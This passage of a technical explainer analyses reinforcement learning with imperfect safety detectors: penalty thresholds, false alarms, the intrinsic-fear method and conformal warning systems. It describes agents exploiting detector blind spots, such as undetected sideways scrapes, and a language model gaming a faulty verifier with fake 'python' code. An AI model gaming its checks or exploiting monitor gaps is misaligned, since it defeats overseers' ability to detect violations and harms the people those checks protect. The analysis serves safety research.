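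If the delay varies unpredictably, the average of γ^d replaces γ^d. Suppose the detector flags half of all collisions immediately and the other half 100 steps later. The average is then 0.68 and C must exceed 0.62, about half of what the designer would need if the second half were never flagged. A late flag therefore still helps, but if the drive ends before the flag arrives and nobody applies the penalty afterwards, the collision counts as a miss.

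### False alarms

Now suppose the detector also raises a false alarm with probability f on each safe step, and every alarm starts the same lasting penalty. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also gives false alarms a fixed probability on every safe step, and notes that real safety feedback is often delayed and sparse as well.

The first false alarm comes after k quiet steps with probability f × (1−f)^k, and the penalty that follows is discounted by γ^k. Adding up over all k gives the discounted weight of false alarms:

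w = f × [1 + γ(1−f) + γ²(1−f)² + …] = f/(1 − γ(1−f)).

This is 0.09 for f = 0.001 and 0.50 for f = 0.01. With one false alarm per hundred steps, the expected penalty for a car that never commits a violation is half that for a car that is trapped from the start.

A careful car that earns nothing now has a return of −wC instead of 0. If the reckless car faces no false alarms, the condition becomes

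C > (1 − qγ^H)/(qγ^H − w),

provided the denominator is positive. For q = 0.5 and f = 0.01 it is 0.45 − 0.50, and no penalty works. The careful car's return is −0.50 × C and the reckless car's is 0.55 − 0.45 × C, so recklessness pays better at every C, and by a growing amount.

This result depends on the false alarms striking only careful driving. That could happen with a proximity sensor that sometimes reports a collision when the car has merely stopped close to a pedestrian. If false alarms strike all driving alike, they lower both returns and largely cancel out. The only difference they make is that an alarm may already have started the penalty before the collision, in which case the collision costs nothing extra. The threshold is then

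C > 1/(q × (γ(1−f))^H) − 1,

which is 1.45 for q = 0.5 and f = 0.01.

| q | No false alarms | f = 0.001, careful driving only | f = 0.01, careful driving only | f = 0.01, all driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.52 | none | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | none | none | 11.2 |
| 0.01 | 110 | none | none | 121 |

A designer who knows only the overall false alarm rate therefore can't tell whether a sufficient penalty exists. Which behaviour sets off the alarms matters more. The agent may also be able to avoid false alarms. For example, if the proximity sensor errs only within a metre of a pedestrian, an optimal car learns to stop two metres away, and w falls to zero.

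### The lowest detection rate counts

So far q has been the same for every collision. Suppose instead that the detector flags 99% of frontal collisions but only 10% of sideways scrapes, and that 95% of the collisions in the test data are frontal. The average detection rate is about 95%, which gives a threshold of 0.17. A designer who sets C to 0.2 to leave a margin will deter frontal collisions. But scraping past the pedestrian still has a full return of 89 out of a possible 100, and deterring it would take a C above 10.

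The proof must rule out every unsafe action, so q in the formula must be the lowest detection rate among the violations the agent can choose to cause. After training, all remaining collisions would be scrapes, so the measured detection rate would drop from 95% to 10% even though the detector had not changed.

Averaging is correct only when the agent can't choose which outcome occurs. If chance alone determines whether a mistake leads to a frontal collision or a scrape, the correct q for that action is the average over both outcomes.

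If the detector never flags scrapes, q is zero and no penalty deters them. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of the same problem in an agent that learns from its own model of costs. A safe action earns 0, and an unsafe one earns 1 and causes a violation that was missing from the model's data. The model predicts no cost for either action, so the agent picks the unsafe one. Each real violation then raises the penalty weight by the same amount, without limit, but the agent's choice never changes because it multiplies that weight by a predicted cost of zero. The designer's detector works perfectly on the real violations in this example, but the agent's model fails to predict them, which does as much damage as a detector that misses them.

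### Random and systematic errors

Whether an agent can seek out a detector's mistakes depends on what causes them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the task or the output. Their detector is a verifier, a program that checks a language model's answers during training. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a violation.

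*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports an experiment that trained small models on sums of decimal numbers with a deliberately faulty verifier. Moderate random errors slowed training but made little difference to final accuracy. Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", one model learned to write imitation program code with a made-up result, and its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the required word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning properly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

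The average error rate at the start predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, either above and below it or on only one side. Training went worse with the one-sided version, even though it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers.

An optimal policy would exploit every blind spot, but a trained agent may not find them all. In the same experiments, triggers that were rare at first and tended to occur with wrong answers became rarer and did no harm. This is somewhat reassuring but not much of a guarantee, because it depends on what the agent happens to try early in training.

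Systematic false alarms did less damage. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese, which avoided the false alarms just as stopping two metres away does in the worked example. The model then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual.

Repeated checks work well when errors are independent across checks. Suppose again that q = 0.5 and f = 0.001, with false alarms on careful driving only, but the detector now checks three times at each step and raises a flag if any check is positive. The detection rate rises to 87.5% and the false alarm rate to 0.3%, and the threshold falls from 1.52 to 0.37. More checks help up to about seven, after which the additional false alarms outweigh the additional detections.

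If the camera cannot make out a pedestrian in dark clothing, seven looks will miss them seven times. Using several different detectors helps only to the extent that they fail on different cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the arithmetic for J judges who each give a score. If every judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the error of the mean score has variance

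σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J−1)/J].

With more judges the first term vanishes, but the second approaches ρσ², which no number of judges can remove.

The correlation can be high even between detectors from different makers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On one set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. These are judgements about language, and people disagree on some of them too, so the figures don't carry over to collision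 sensors. But they give a reason not to multiply the miss rates of several detectors as if they were independent.

The designer also can't discover an error the judges share by comparing them with one another. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same scores are always consistent with a different true quality, if every judge's error shifts to match. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion for an agent that sees only a faulty reward. Their example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The robot can't tell whether the shower is really that good and the reward for baking cakes is the faulty one. They show that if any true reward and any fault are possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Their positive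 results assume that the reward is known to be correct in some states.

For the car, a designer could get such a fixed point from spot checks. If an accurate but expensive inspection covers a random tenth of all collisions, and the car cannot tell which, every kind of collision has a q of at least 0.1, and a C of just over 10 is enough (as long as careful driving sets off no false alarms). Egashira and colleagues tried something similar, substituting a correct verifier on some training steps. One step in ten was mostly enough to fix the levelling-off, but stopping the collapse took a correct verifier on every second step. In their setup, a reward from the correct verifier counted no more than one from the faulty verifier, whereas the threshold requires a penalty large enough to make up for how rarely it is applied.

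### The cost of a rare, huge penalty

In theory, a larger C compensates for a low q, as long as q isn't zero and false alarms are rare. An optimal agent would correctly weigh a 1% chance of an enormous penalty, but an agent in training has to learn the average penalty from examples, most of which will contain no penalty.

Set C exactly at the threshold in the case without false alarms. The average full return from the unsafe action is then 0 for every q, but individual returns vary widely:

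| q | Full return if flagged | Full return if missed | Chance that 20 collisions bring no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0% |
| 0.5 | −100 | 100 | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | −900 | 100 | 12% |
| 0.01 | −9,900 | 100 | 82% |

At q = 0.01, a car that has collided 20 times has most likely received the best possible return every time, and will have learned to favour colliding. The first flag then brings a return of −9,900, which outweighs everything else the car has learned from that batch of data. Rare examples are also easy to lose. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) points out that large negative rewards stop deterring a standard deep-learning agent once the catastrophes have dropped out of its stored experience.

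*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) makes the underlying argument assuming a perfect detector. Suppose a drive ends in an accident with probability p and then scores −r, and otherwise scores between −1 and 1. Accidents lower the average score by about p × r. If that is negligible, the agent may accept accidents in exchange for more successful manoeuvres, so r has to be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the score is then about p × r², which is larger than r. For the accident probability the paper considers, one in a billion, both r and the variance must be far above a billion.

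Missed violations add to this. If the detector flags only a fraction q of accidents, the designer must raise the penalty to r/q to keep the same average. The penalty then arrives with probability p × q, and the variance becomes

pq × (r/q)² = pr²/q.

If an accident happens in one drive out of 1,000 and carries a penalty of 10,000, the average loss is 10 per drive. With a perfect detector, the agent needs about 100,000 drives to estimate this loss with a standard error of 1. If the detector catches only 1% of accidents (q = 0.01), the penalty must be a million to keep the average loss at 10. The agent then receives the penalty once in 100,000 drives on average and needs about 10 million drives for the same precision.

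A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the return the agent would normally get. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. They add that an agent must sample about 1/p drives on average to see one accident. If the detector misses some accidents, the agent needs 1/(pq) drives on average to see a flagged one.

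The argument applies most strongly to agents that learn only from drives they sample themselves. An agent with a good model, such as SMBPO, can generate as many collisions as it needs, but if the detector misses 99% of them, the penalty is just as rare in the generated data.

Correcting the reward statistically doesn't avoid the noise either. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) shows how to construct a reward that is right on average when the error rates are known. Applied to a one-off penalty P, the method would subtract P × (1−f)/(q−f) for every flagged step and add P × f/(q−f) for every unflagged step. The average is then exactly −P for a violation and 0 for a safe step. For q = 0.5 and f = 0.01, the penalty for a flag is about twice P. As q approaches f, both amounts grow without limit, because a flag becomes almost as likely on a safe step as on a violation. Gupta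 and Joshi describe the same dependence in language model training, where under random errors the learning signal shrinks in proportion to q − f. The correction also needs the right rates for each kind of violation. If the designer uses average rates, scrapes remain as attractive as before relative to frontal collisions.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should not depend on the learned reward. In their design, the agent learns only preferences, such as a target speed and which cars to let through. A planner that does not learn then looks for a path that fits those preferences and satisfies hard constraints, such as never coming close to another vehicle's predicted position. This design needs no rare penalty, so the variance problem disappears. But the planner relies on the car's sensors for those positions, and the paper treats sensing as well understood. If the sensors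 miss a pedestrian, the planner can't apply the constraint to that pedestrian.

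## Intrinsic fear: a learned classifier of dangerous states

A neural network agent that has learned to avoid a penalty can later lose that behavior. Lipton and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2016 and revised it in 2018. They add a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe (their word for a violation) is near. The agent receives a penalty for entering any state that the fear model predicts is dangerous, before a catastrophe occurs. The paper also contains an early analysis of the harm that errors in such a classifier can cause.

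### How an agent forgets a catastrophe

The method builds on the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that estimates Q\*. The agent stores each step in a replay buffer and repeatedly adjusts the network to fit samples from the buffer. Because all states share the network's weights, fitting one state alters the estimates for others, which would not happen in a table with a separate entry for each state. These changes can erase earlier learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

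As the agent learns to avoid crashes, they become rarer in its training data. If the buffer holds only the latest million steps, it contains no crashes after a million steps without one. Keeping all past steps only slows the decline. A hundred crashes in the first 100,000 steps make up one sample in 1,000, but if no more occur, they make up one in 100,000 after ten million steps. However large the penalty, the estimates for dangerous actions then drift until the agent tries one again.

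Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show this. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, and each step moves it 0.01 left or right, plus random noise. The reward equals the position, but beyond 1 the player falls off and the episode ends, so the solution is to turn back before the edge. A DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human oversight in Atari games, also attributes an agent's repeated catastrophes to forgetting.

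Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested whether agents forget a safety rule when their task changes. A simulated robot arm had to turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat the sequence, all without tipping a coffee mug. With a standard algorithm for constrained problems, violations jumped when the arm moved on to the button and again in the second round, although the rule had not changed. For another agent, the researchers subtracted a penalty for tilting the mug from the reward and discouraged changes to weights that had mattered in earlier tasks. Its violations did not jump, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for the first agent.

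A rare penalty can also become ineffective while it is still in the data. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on harmless requests in which acting without checking first occasionally caused irreversible damage. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, samples several attempts at a request, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight causes harm, its score approaches −2.65 however large the penalty is, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. Even when the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, most hazardous episodes still ended in harm. The thresholds for C assume an agent that maximises the rewards as written, so they don't apply to an algorithm that rescales the rewards in this way.

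### Training the fear model

The designer supplies a rule that recognises a catastrophe after it has happened, a penalty weight λ, and a number of steps k called the fear radius. A danger state is one from which the agent could reach a catastrophe in fewer than k steps. The agent may still be able to escape, so the danger states can extend well beyond the irrecoverable ones. Lipton and colleagues assume that an optimal policy for the task rarely enters danger states.

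Training repeats these steps:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated Q, or occasionally a random one, and stores the result in the replay buffer.
2. If a catastrophe follows, the program puts the last k states into a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states into a safe buffer.
3. The program samples steps from the replay buffer and computes a target for each: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′). Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over actions a′, and F(s′) is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1. If the episode ended at s′, the target is r − λ.
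4. It adjusts the Q-network towards these targets.
5. It trains the fear model on a batch drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.

The published target omits γ, though the paper's ordinary Q-learning target includes it. Lipton and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero because large values otherwise made training less stable.

Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep its contents permanently, so the fear model always has examples of them. The Q-network still learns from the ordinary replay buffer and can forget the danger, but it can now relearn it without a catastrophe. When the agent enters the edge of the danger zone, the fear penalty lowers the Q-network's estimates there, and the agent can turn back. This works only if the zone includes states from which the agent can still turn back, so the fear radius has to be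 at least as long as the detection horizon, H.

Training on equal numbers of danger and safe states also inflates the fear model's output, which Lipton and colleagues describe as a probability of catastrophe. Suppose the danger buffer holds 1,000 states and the safe buffer 999,000. Each danger state then appears in training 999 times as often as each safe one. A well-trained fear model would output 0.91 for a kind of state that led to a catastrophe within k steps on 1% of visits, and 0.5 for one that did so on 0.1% of visits.

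This makes the method tolerant of random misses. Suppose the detector flags only one catastrophe in ten. The states just before a catastrophe then go into the danger buffer a tenth of the time, and with the same buffer sizes the fear model still gives them 0.99. With a plain penalty, the same detector would cut the average deterrent to a tenth. But the method inflates false alarms in the same way. The fear model outputs 0.5 for a harmless state that precedes a false alarm on 0.1% of visits, and this output rises as the agent improves and the safe buffer outgrows the danger buffer. The lowest detection rate still matters when it is zero, because the fear model never learns a kind of catastrophe that the detector never flags. If the episode continues after such a catastrophe, the states that led to it can even end up in the safe buffer.

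### What the two theorems bound

The fear penalty changes the reward, so it could make the agent worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues prove two upper bounds on this drop in performance, for rewards between 0 and 1. They measure a policy by its average reward per step, defined as (1−γ) times its discounted return.

Theorem 1 assumes a perfect fear model. If an optimal policy for the original task enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then the policy that is optimal under the fear penalty has an average reward on the original task at most λε below the optimum. This holds because the penalty lowers the original policy's average reward by at most λε. The new policy does at least as well under the penalty, since it is optimal there, and removing the penalty cannot lower its reward.

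For example, suppose the original optimal policy averages a reward of 0.80 per step and spends 1% of its steps in the danger zone (ε = 1%). With λ = 5, the new policy averages at least 0.75. With λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, the bound on the loss rises to 0.4. If ε is 2.5% at that λ, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

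Theorem 1 limits the loss of reward but not the number of catastrophes, which can rise. Suppose the original optimal policy earns 0.80 and never has a catastrophe, but spends 1% of its steps in the danger zone. At λ = 5, its fear penalty is 0.05, which leaves 0.75. Another policy earns 0.79 but has a catastrophe once every 1,000 steps, with six steps of full fear each time. Its penalty is only 0.03, which leaves 0.76, so the agent switches to the policy with catastrophes. Theorem 1 still holds, because the agent's reward before the penalty has fallen by only 0.01. A larger λ would strengthen this preference, since the safer policy spends more time in the danger zone.

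The penalty here also serves a different purpose from C in Lemma 3.1, which makes safe behaviour optimal even when crashing would otherwise earn more reward. Lipton and colleagues assume that the best policy for the original reward already avoids danger, and use fear to help the agent learn and remember that policy. If crashing earns more reward, ε may be large, which would make Theorem 1 useless.

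Theorem 2 considers a fear model learned from data. It compares the policy that is optimal under the learned fear model with the one that is optimal under a perfect one. Both are scored with the perfect model's penalties included. With probability at least 1−δ, the average loss is at most a constant times

λ × (1−γ)/(1−γ_plan) × [VC + ln(1/δ)]/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1−γ_plan).

- N is the number of labelled states, and more of them reduce the loss.
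- VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the classifier is. It is the largest number of points that the classifier can label in every possible combination. A single cut-off on a line, with everything above it counted as dangerous, has a VC dimension of 1.
- λ multiplies the classifier's errors, because each error adds or removes a penalty of up to λ.
- γ_plan is the discount factor that the agent uses for planning, which may be lower than the true γ.

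The proof uses a constant of 3,200 for the classifier's error. With a VC dimension of 1,000, δ = 0.05, λ = 0.5 and γ_plan = γ, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 16 million labelled states, or about 1.3 billion if λ = 40. Neural networks for Atari games have far more than 1,000 weights, so the theorem is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter.

Planning with a lower discount factor helps less than the formula suggests. If γ is 0.99, lowering γ_plan from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the first term but raises the second from 0 to 0.5. Ignoring constants, a lower γ_plan tightens the bound only when the first term exceeds 1, and the bound then exceeds the full range of the reward.

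In standard learning theory, the error falls in proportion to 1/N only when the labels are correct and some classifier in the chosen class reproduces them exactly. When labels are noisy, the error usually falls in proportion to 1/√N, and only to the level of the best available classifier. Theorem 2 therefore covers errors from having too little data, a much narrower range than the detector errors a designer has to worry about.

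### Errors on the states that the new policy visits

The proof of Theorem 2 requires the fear model to be accurate on the states that the new policy visits. Learning theory guarantees accuracy only on states drawn from the same distribution as the training data, which came from earlier policies. The fear model causes part of the difference between the new states and the training data, because it is meant to change where the agent goes. If it causes a car to leave the left lane, the car will spend its time in the right lane, where the fear model may have few training examples.

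Lipton and colleagues address this in an appendix by adding a term for the shift in visited states between one update of the fear model and the next. The shift is the sum, over all states, of the absolute change in visiting frequency. The term is λ/(1−γ_plan) times the shift, and more data does not reduce it. Their definition of the loss would multiply the term by a further 1−γ, which leaves λ times the shift when γ_plan = γ. At λ = 40, the term then reaches 1 if the agent moves 1.25% of its steps to different states.

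They expect the shift to shrink as training settles. This is plausible, but a small change in the fear model can reverse which of two actions has the higher Q-value, and one reversed choice can send the agent down a completely different route. The buffers also hold states from all of training, so the new policy may differ from most of the policies that supplied the data, even if it barely differs from the last one.

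Later experiments confirm that the shift is a practical problem. *SEVI* (2026) tested classifiers that predict whether a robot's movements will end in a violation. Under changed conditions, a conventional classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.66 on one task and 0.58 on inserting a USB plug. Guessing would give 0.5 on either task. A version that estimates its uncertainty reached 0.80 and 0.74. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), a learned classifier that blocked dangerous actions reduced catastrophes in unfamiliar grid worlds. With more than 100 training environments, however, the agent solved fewer unfamiliar grid worlds than a plain DQN did, possibly because of false alarms.

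A safety classifier's training data may also lack examples of the actions it will have to evaluate. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a classifier trained only on data from a cautious policy, which might never grasp a bag. In use, the classifier had to evaluate actions such as dragging the bag along a table, which were probably missing from its training data.

Methods differ in how they handle old data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps separate safe and unsafe buffers, as Lipton and colleagues do, so that the predictor still trains on failures after they become rare. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trains a network to predict how many steps remain before an unsafe state, up to a fixed horizon, which gives more detail than a yes-or-no label. For some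 algorithms, it discards data from older policies to keep the examples close to current behaviour, but this brings back the risk of forgetting.

### The experiments

In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a λ of 40. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Five steps of warning are enough because a single step to the left takes the player away from the edge. The penalty is also very large compared with the reward. A fear-model output of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.4 per step, as much as the player gains by standing at 1.0 instead of 0.6.

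The radius mattered more in Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task in which the cart must also stay on the screen. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model signaled danger exactly five moves before each catastrophe, too late to correct the pole. In the successful runs, it often gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.5, which let the agent distinguish mild danger from certain failure. Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20, and the agents with a fear model did far better than plain DQNs, which settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

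They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this did no better than a plain DQN. Ferguson and Law (2018) had a similar result in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*. Their simulated car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of training steps. When they began some episodes from the starting positions of earlier failures, the car drove more cautiously but earned no more reward on average. Forgetting may not explain all of its crashes, since its observations were noisy and the other vehicle moved at random.

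For three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 and a λ of 0.5:

- **Asteroids:** the agent earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes than a plain DQN.
- **Freeway:** a plain DQN earned nothing in a few thousand episodes of trying to get a chicken across a road, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly.
- **Seaquest:** the agent earned more reward, but its catastrophe rate was about the same.

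The Freeway result probably has little to do with forgetting. The game gives points only for a completed crossing, so the fear penalty supplied feedback where there had been almost none. In Seaquest, Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent traded lives for points. The player scores by shooting fish and dies by touching them, so a good policy may well spend a lot of time near danger, contrary to the method's assumption. The program recognised every lost life correctly in all three games, so the experiments don't test what happens when the catastrophe detector is wrong.

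### Later fear penalties

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, trained a fear model from 38 short examples of approaching danger and 38 of safe movement, so the agent did not have to experience the danger first. In their test, an agent walks along a pavement beside a road, and stepping into the road ends the episode without any penalty. Episodes averaged 115 steps without fear. An earlier design, which always gave at least a small fear penalty, shortened them to 61 steps because ending the episode stopped the penalties. The new model penalises the agent only when its last few observations resemble the examples closely enough. Episodes lasted 129 steps with a low threshold for resemblance and 135 with a medium one, but only 108 with a high one, fewer than without fear. None of these agents reached the goal reliably.

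*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines predicted fear with the threshold from Lemma 3.1 in a design for self-driving cars. Fear is a weighted average of the predicted risk of a violation and the model's uncertainty. The design subtracts fear from the value of each state and gives violations a large negative value. When fear exceeds a threshold during training, an expert policy takes over and the agent learns from the expert's actions. In simulated traffic with deliberately dangerous drivers, the collision rate on unseen scenarios was 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for a standard algorithm. The expert's help may account for much of this difference.

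Hu and colleagues' formula for the violation penalty makes too little allowance for fear on safe routes, because it subtracts fear once from the whole return, whereas the value function subtracts it at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and a fear weight of 1, the formula gives a total penalty of 11.7. If the fear model predicts full danger at every step of a safe route that earns nothing, the route's value is −99. A route that earns 1 per step without any fear and then ends in a collision has a value of about −1, so the agent prefers it. The penalty would have to be about 120 to prevent this. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is highly unusual, and they do not present their method as a guarantee of safety.

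## Warning systems with a guaranteed miss rate

The penalty thresholds for an imperfect detector depend on its detection rate q, which the designer has to estimate from past violations, and there may be only a few dozen of these. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a limit on the miss rate even from so few examples, without assuming that the detector is accurate.

### Setting the alarm from past violations

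Suppose a detector gives every state a danger score, and a designer has the scores of 19 past violations. The designer sets the alarm to go off at the lowest of these scores or above, so it misses a new violation only if that violation scores lower than all 19. If the new violation is the same kind as the old ones, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 20, or 5%.

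With N examples and the alarm set at the j-th lowest score, the chance of a miss is j/(N+1). The lowest miss rate a designer can guarantee is therefore 1/(N+1), which is 5% for 19 examples and 1% for 99. A designer with 99 examples who accepts a 5% miss rate can set the alarm at the fifth-lowest score, so a few odd examples can't lower the threshold much.

A useless detector can still meet the guaranteed miss rate, but only by raising many false alarms. If the scores were random numbers, the alarm with 19 examples would still miss only 5% of violations, but it would go off in 95% of safe cases. Having too few examples also causes false alarms. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) proves that an alarm that relies only on the ranking of scores must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (N+1) × ε to guarantee a miss rate of ε with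 N examples. With nine examples and a guaranteed miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rate is at least 50%. With enough examples and a good score, false alarms can be rare. In the paper's tests on recorded driving, mostly with about 50 unsafe examples, false alarm rates were often below 1%.

The promised 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 19 examples that the designer might have collected, so the true rate for any one set can be higher. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the true rate. With 19 examples, the true rate is above 5% for 38% of sets and above 10% for 14%.

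Being 95% sure of a particular alarm takes more examples. With the alarm at the lowest score, its true miss rate exceeds 5% only if none of the N examples came from the lowest-scoring 5% of violations. For independent examples the chance of that is 0.95^N, which drops below 5% at N = 59. (The formula that Luo and colleagues use for this kind of guarantee asks for about 600, because it ignores how rare the misses are.)

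| Promised miss rate | Unsafe examples needed, on average | Unsafe examples needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

### A drone and a person who presses stop

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* applies the method to cases where nobody can write down what counts as unsafe. A person watches a robot's runs and stops any that look unsafe, which marks the last state of each stopped run as an error. The score of a new state is its squared distance to the nearest error minus its squared distance to the nearest safe state, so here a low score means danger. Designers usually need separate examples for defining the score and setting the threshold. The researchers prove that the same errors can be used for both if each is scored against the others, which helps when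 there are only 25.

The first test used a simulated drone whose planner did not know about the obstacles and crashed in 52% of runs. With data from 25 crashes, the lowest miss rate the warning system could guarantee was 1/26, or 3.8%. At a target miss rate of 20%, about 10% of all runs could have ended in a crash without a warning, but none of the 50 test runs with the alarm ended in a crash. In 20 repeats of the experiment with fresh data and 500 test runs, crashes without a warning stayed within the limit at every target.

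In a harder test, a drone steered by camera had to fly through a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45. For each of 20 random splits, the researchers built the alarm from 30 stopped and 100 safe flights and tested it on the other 70. The average miss rate was below the target at every setting. The paper shows false alarms only in graphs. In the obstacle task, using both distances gave fewer false alarms than using either alone, and only a random forest, a standard type of classifier, did as well as using both.

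Under this guarantee, an alarm counts as a success even if it goes off at the moment the person would have pressed stop. That may be too late, unless the person stopped the runs early.

### Warning a test pilot

Test pilots fly abrupt manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still uncertain, and they need to know when to break off. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) studies a manoeuvre in which a rudder input is held one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A violation occurs if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the alarm is required to come 0.25 seconds before that.

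The researchers simulated the manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft until they had 50 unsafe runs, enough to promise a miss rate of about 2%. From each they took the readings 0.25 seconds before the violation, and used these as the unsafe examples. The alarm works in three steps:

1. A linear model predicts the readings 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three.
2. The prediction gets the same kind of nearest-neighbour score as in the drone study.
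3. The alarm goes off if the score is at or below the conformal threshold.

The alarm was built from ten different datasets and tested on 500 runs. The miss rate stayed below the target throughout, even though an alarm that came less than 0.25 seconds before the violation counted as a miss.

Because the method fixes the miss rate, warning earlier causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues tried only one warning time, so they didn't measure how false alarms increase as warnings come earlier. Their comparisons do show that the increase is real and that forecasting offsets part of it. Without the prediction step, the alarm went off in more of the safe runs at the same target miss rate. An alarm that used the predicted sideways acceleration also did better than one that used the current value. It was the only alternative to match or beat the full method, but it needs a known limit such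 as 0.5 g.

Forecasting is easy under these conditions because the simulated aircraft was itself linear. A quarter of a second is also roughly a person's reaction time to a simple signal, so the pilot has little time to recover.

### Can the certificate support a penalty?

If these miss rates are accurate, they are lower than they need to be for a penalty to work. In the worked example with H = 10 and γ = 0.99, lowering the detection rate q from 1 to 0.95 raises the threshold for C only from 0.11 to 0.16, and at q = 0.5 the threshold is 1.2. Five unsafe examples are enough to establish with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 50%.

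However, the penalty depends on the lowest detection rate, and the certificate guarantees only the average rate. A detector that never flags sideways scrapes can still have a 5% miss rate if scrapes make up 5% of past violations.

A designer can set a separate threshold for each kind of violation. Luo and colleagues build on this variant, called Mondrian conformal prediction. With ten kinds, eight examples of each are enough to be 95% sure that the detection rate is at least 50% for all ten. That is only eighty examples in total, but the designer has to know the kinds in advance. The agent may also still find a version within a kind that the detector always misses.

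The certificate also doesn't cover false alarms, so the designer has to measure them separately on safe runs. Early warnings make this harder, because a flag that starts the −C penalties while the agent could still avoid the violation counts as a false alarm under the penalty theorem.

Training against the detector does more damage, because new violations no longer resemble the old ones. If the agent learns to avoid every alarm, the miss rate among its remaining violations is 100%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that calibrated sets lose their guarantee when they are used to choose a policy.

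The drone study shows this happening. It suggests that a calibrated danger score could serve as a penalty in reinforcement learning, and it tested a similar penalty on the planner for entering the suspected unsafe region. At a target miss rate of 10%, the crash rate fell only from 52% to 30%. Treating the region as almost forbidden gave a crash rate of 32%. The remaining crashes were concentrated at the corners of the obstacles, where the region had gaps.

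They also give a bound on the damage. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new violations, which is the largest difference in probability that any group of violations can show between the two. The miss rate is then at most

ε + [N/(N+1)] × (2d − d²).

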